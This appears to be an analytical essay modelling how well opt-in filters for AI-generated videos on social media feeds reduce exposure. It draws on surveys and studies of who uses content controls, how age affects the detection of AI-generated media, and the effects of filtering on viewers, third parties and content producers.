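Take 100 items, of which 20 are AI-generated, and a filter that recognises half of those and removes everything it recognises. It removes 10 items, and the feed fills the empty slots from the same pool. On average, two of the ten new items are AI-generated, and the filter removes one of them, which leaves another slot to fill. Once every slot is full, the feed contains about 11.1 AI-generated items: 10 from the first round, 1 from the second, 0.1 from the third, and so on. In general, exposure with the filter on is

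*p*′ = *p*(1 − *rk*) / (1 − *prk*),

and average exposure across all viewing is *up*′ + (1 − *u*)*p*.

The formula leaves out false positives, which make little difference here. If the filter also removed 2 percent of human-made items, exposure would be 11.3 percent instead of 11.1 percent.

The table compares this feed with one that is 59 percent AI-generated, the share of slop that Kapwing counted on its new TikTok account. In every case, the filter recognises half of the AI-generated content (50 percent recall) and removes everything it recognises.

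| | Feed 20% AI-generated | Feed 59% AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| One person, filter on | 11.1% | 41.8% |
| Average, 3% of viewing filtered | 19.7% | 58.5% |
| Average, 45% filtered | 16.0% | 51.3% |
| Average, 69% filtered | 13.9% | 47.2% |
| Average, 90% filtered | 12.0% | 43.6% |

Refilling weakens a filter more as AI-generated content becomes more common, because more of the replacements are AI-generated. The same filter cuts exposure by 44 percent in the first feed but by only 29 percent in the second. It would need a recall of about 66 percent to cut exposure by 44 percent in the second feed.

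At 3 percent uptake, perfect detection would lower average exposure in the first feed only from 19.7 to 19.4 percent. Keeping the mediocre detector but raising uptake to 90 percent would lower it to 12 percent.

### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated share, *p* | 20% | Assumed |
| | 59% | Measured on one new account, for slop only |
| Recall, *r* | 50% | Rough estimate from labelling audits |
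| Share removed, *k* | 100% | Assumed |
| Filtered viewing, *u* | 3% | Assumed from the measured uptake of similar opt-in settings |
| | 90% | Assumed from how many people keep other defaults |

*k* is the most doubtful value, because TikTok and Pinterest promise only to show less AI-generated content. If a control removed half of the AI-generated content it recognised, such content would still make up 15.8 percent of what its user saw in the first feed. If that control covered 90 percent of viewing, average exposure would be 16.2 percent, slightly higher than with a control that removes everything it recognises but covers only 45 percent of viewing.

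The 90 percent figure may be too high for a setting that people can easily change. *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025), from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, reports a randomised trial of ways to encourage children to use content controls when signing up to a mock social media platform. When the option "don't recommend harmful content" was preselected, 69 percent kept it. More people would probably keep a filter that was deep in a menu rather than on the sign-up screen, but some users may like AI-generated videos more than harmful ones and so turn the filter off.

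Filters may also cover a smaller share of viewing than of users. Jhaver (2024), in *Personal Moderation Configurations on Facebook*, asked 1,061 American Facebook users how they would set a hypothetical control for upsetting or offensive posts. People with more signs of Facebook addiction chose slightly looser settings. If heavy users also avoid AI filters, a filter used by 3 percent of users will cover less than 3 percent of viewing.

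But people who opt in may have unusually AI-heavy feeds. If their feeds would be 40 percent AI-generated without the filter, while everyone else's stayed at 20 percent, a filter covering 3 percent of viewing would lower the overall average by about 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.27.

### Who uses content controls

Past experience of online harm and concern about it predict the use of safety tools better than age does. Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*, surveyed 1,067 British adults about seven tools, including blocking, reporting and changing what a feed recommends. Among people who knew they could change their feed, the odds of having done so were 65 percent higher for those who had witnessed harmful content and twice as high for those who had received it directly.

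Digital skill predicted the use of only two tools, blocking and unfollowing. Older people were less likely to unfollow accounts, but age didn't predict the use of any other tool. These results may understate the importance of skill, because each comparison left out people who had never heard of the tool, and everyone in the sample was comfortable enough online to complete a web survey. Only 40 percent knew they could turn off a feed's personalisation.

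Ofcom's *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective* (2024) found that 26 percent of users had tried content controls at least once, while 47 percent knew of them but had never used them. Of those who had tried them, 44 percent noticed no change. The 26 percent isn't comparable with the 3 percent in the calculation, since someone who tried a control once may have turned it off.

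The most common reasons for not using the controls were being happy with the content (68 percent) and not needing them (66 percent). Only 10 percent said they couldn't find them. For an AI filter, being happy with the feed is an ambiguous answer. Someone may enjoy an AI-generated video of an animal rescue because they believe the rescue happened, and so have no reason to filter it out.

### Who is worst at spotting AI-generated media

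Most of the evidence suggests that older people find it harder to recognize AI-generated content. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 to judge 20 pictures each, drawn from a mix of real photographs and portraits from two image generators. The average score was 85 percent. On phones, scores fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or 18 points between the ages of 30 and 60, compared with about 7 points on computers. The phone result is more relevant to feeds, but participants chose their own device, so the device may not explain the whole difference.

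*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalysed the same data using *d*′, which measures how well people tell two things apart and is zero for someone who is guessing. *d*′ fell from 2.33 for people in their twenties to 0.87 for those in their sixties. A person with no bias towards either answer would be right about 88 percent of the time at the first value and about 67 percent at the second.

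A smaller experiment also found an age difference. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 61 younger and 86 older adults to rate how real 80 faces looked. Both groups rated the fakes as more real than the genuine photographs, and the difference was larger in the older group. The team had discarded fakes with obvious flaws, so the task was harder than judging a generator's typical output.

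Video results are less consistent. *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* found that older adults were worse at identifying deepfake videos, while education and belief in one's own ability made no consistent difference. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found instead that detection rose by 3.3 percentage points for every ten years of age. But that study used a single deepfake, which most participants missed, so its result could be specific to that video and is weaker evidence than a test with many items.

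Technical skill seems to help only a little. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of fake audio with 1,768 participants, self-rated IT experts had a median score of 72 percent, compared with about 67 percent for everyone else.

Young people's advantage may also shrink as generators improve. The portraits Kim and Kim used date from July 2025. *Gen Z’s Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You’d Expect* (Dozier, 2026) describes a Yale poll from spring 2026 that tested people on headshots from a newer Google model. Most of those aged 18 to 34 were confident that they could spot AI-generated content, but 80 percent of them identified the AI images only half the time. The test used four headshots, so it measures individual ability very roughly.

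### Why the people who opt in may need it least

To turn on an opt-in filter, a person usually has to notice AI-generated content, dislike it and find the setting. The people who use the filter can therefore usually recognise at least some of this content already, because someone who takes every generated video for a real one gets no prompt to look for a filter.

Younger adults were also more negative about AI than older adults in two surveys. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 Americans, found that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 35 percent of those 65 and older. The older group was more often unsure, and only 20 percent of them had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. eMarketer's *Gen Z’s AI ad skepticism puts brand authenticity under the microscope* cites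 a Gallup survey in which 66 percent of adults under 30 viewed businesses' use of AI to create adverts negatively, compared with 46 percent of those 60 and older.

Misplaced confidence could also keep people from using a filter. *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers* found that older adults were sure they could tell AI presenters from real people in health videos, but did so poorly. Kim and Kim's participants judged their own ability better, since those who felt more confident also scored higher.

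This argument is tentative for two reasons. First, Kim and Kim found no link between people's attitude to AI and their accuracy, so disliking AI-generated content doesn't make someone good at recognising it. *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* found that people who trusted AI-generated answers more were worse at spotting AI-enhanced pictures of dental patients, but trust in a chatbot's answers isn't the same as a general attitude to AI. Second, nobody seems to have measured filter use and detection ability in the same people.

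The other reason is that older people don't seem to reject filters they are offered. In Jhaver's survey, 66 percent of participants chose to limit upsetting posts to some degree, and both older people and women preferred stricter settings. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, women in their sixties scored 16 points lower than men of the same age. If these preferences carry over to AI-generated content, some of the people most at risk would accept a filter they would never have looked for.

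Low uptake limits a filter's protection more than differences in who turns it on. Suppose a quarter of people are fooled by three in ten of the AI-generated videos they see, and the rest by one in ten. Each group then accounts for half of all deceptions. If 1 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second turn on a filter, overall uptake is 3.25 percent, and filter users account for 2.5 percent of the deceptions that would otherwise occur. If the same overall uptake were spread evenly across both groups, that share would rise only to 3.25 percent. If the filter were on by default and 90 percent of each group kept it, the share would be 90 percent.

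### Harms to the person watching

A personal filter works best against annoyance. If every AI-generated video irritates someone equally, the filter in the first feed removes 44 percent of the irritation. The benefit may be larger for someone bothered most by obvious slop, provided the detector is also better at recognising it.

The filter protects less well against deception, because the items that fool people also tend to get past detectors. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms had labelled only about a third of the realistic fakes about wars, floods and elections. If the filter caught that share of realistic fakes and 50 percent of all AI-generated content, someone using it would see about 26 percent fewer realistic fakes once other posts had replaced the removed ones.

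Fakes can also make people doubt real recordings. In an experiment with 100 people, *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) found that realistic AI-generated videos disrupted viewers' confidence in the authentic videos they watched afterwards. Participants in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* recognised real audio less reliably than most kinds of fake. A filter might reduce this doubt by showing people fewer fakes, but it could also make them too trusting. In the first feed, someone who assumed that everything left after filtering was real would be wrong about one item in nine.

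### Harms to everyone else

A filter changes only what its user sees, so it does little for people harmed by what others see. If 10,000 people would have come across a deepfake of a woman in their feeds, more than 9,800 still would if filters covered 3 percent of viewing and caught half of AI-generated content. The number of views is also a poor measure of the harm to her, because one view by her employer may matter more than a thousand by strangers. People can also share the video in private messages, which feed filters don't cover.

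Elections have a similar problem. Dozier mentions AI-generated attack adverts in New York, Virginia and Texas. A voter who filters them out stops them from influencing their own vote, but is still governed by whoever wins. Fakes can affect markets in the same way. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread through verified accounts and briefly moved share prices. An investor who never saw the picture could still have lost money because others did.

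Human creators lose income when AI-generated work takes their audience. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) warns that this could also reduce their incentive to invest in quality, although its model is theoretical and doesn't measure actual losses. If people watch the same number of items and each view pays the same, a filter covering 3 percent of viewing would raise human creators' income by 0.3 percent in the first feed, or about $3 for someone who earns $1,000 a month. At 90 percent coverage the gain would be $100, or about $380 in the feed that is 59 percent AI-generated.

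### Could enough users drive producers out?

These larger gains suggest that personal filters could also protect people who don't use them. If enough people turned one on, AI-generated videos would reach fewer people and earn less, and some producers might stop making them. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) argues that creator payouts make it attractive to produce slop that users despise. Widespread filtering would impose an automatic loss of reach or earnings on creators who disclose AI use. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), they currently face no such loss compared with similar human creators.

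How far exposure would fall depends on whether the filter recognises a producer's videos. The table again uses a feed that is 20 percent AI-generated and a recall of 50 percent.

| Viewing filtered | All AI-generated items | Producers always recognised | Producers never recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −1.3% | −3% | +0.3% |
| 45% | −20% | −45% | +5% |
| 90% | −40% | −90% | +10% |

The figures are changes in views. Revenue should change by about the same percentage if it is proportional to engagement. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) assumes this in its model of a platform that takes a commission, typically 30 to 45 percent.

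People would have to do 56 percent of their viewing with the filter on to cut total views of AI-generated content by a quarter, or 86 percent in the feed that is 59 percent AI-generated. A filter that catches half of AI-generated content (50 percent recall) could not halve those views in either feed, even if everyone used it.

An individual producer might give up sooner. A producer whose videos are always recognised and whose costs equal 80 percent of revenue starts losing money once filters cover more than 20 percent of viewing. If costs are only 10 percent of revenue, filters would have to cover more than 90 percent. Cheap automated production is closer to the second case, so the producers most responsible for slop may be the hardest to drive out with filters.

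Opt-in uptake of 1 to 3 percent is far too low to make a producer with costs at 80 percent of revenue lose money. In the Ipsos survey, 45 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out AI-generated music. If the same share of video viewers wanted a filter, a little under half of those who wanted one would have to use it before the producer lost money.

Even then, some of the lost views would go to AI producers whose videos the filter misses. These producers gain as much as human creators do, because the filter treats their videos as human-made. The more people use the filter, the more a producer gains by hiding the use of AI. If many did so, recall would fall, and the filter would also protect its users less.
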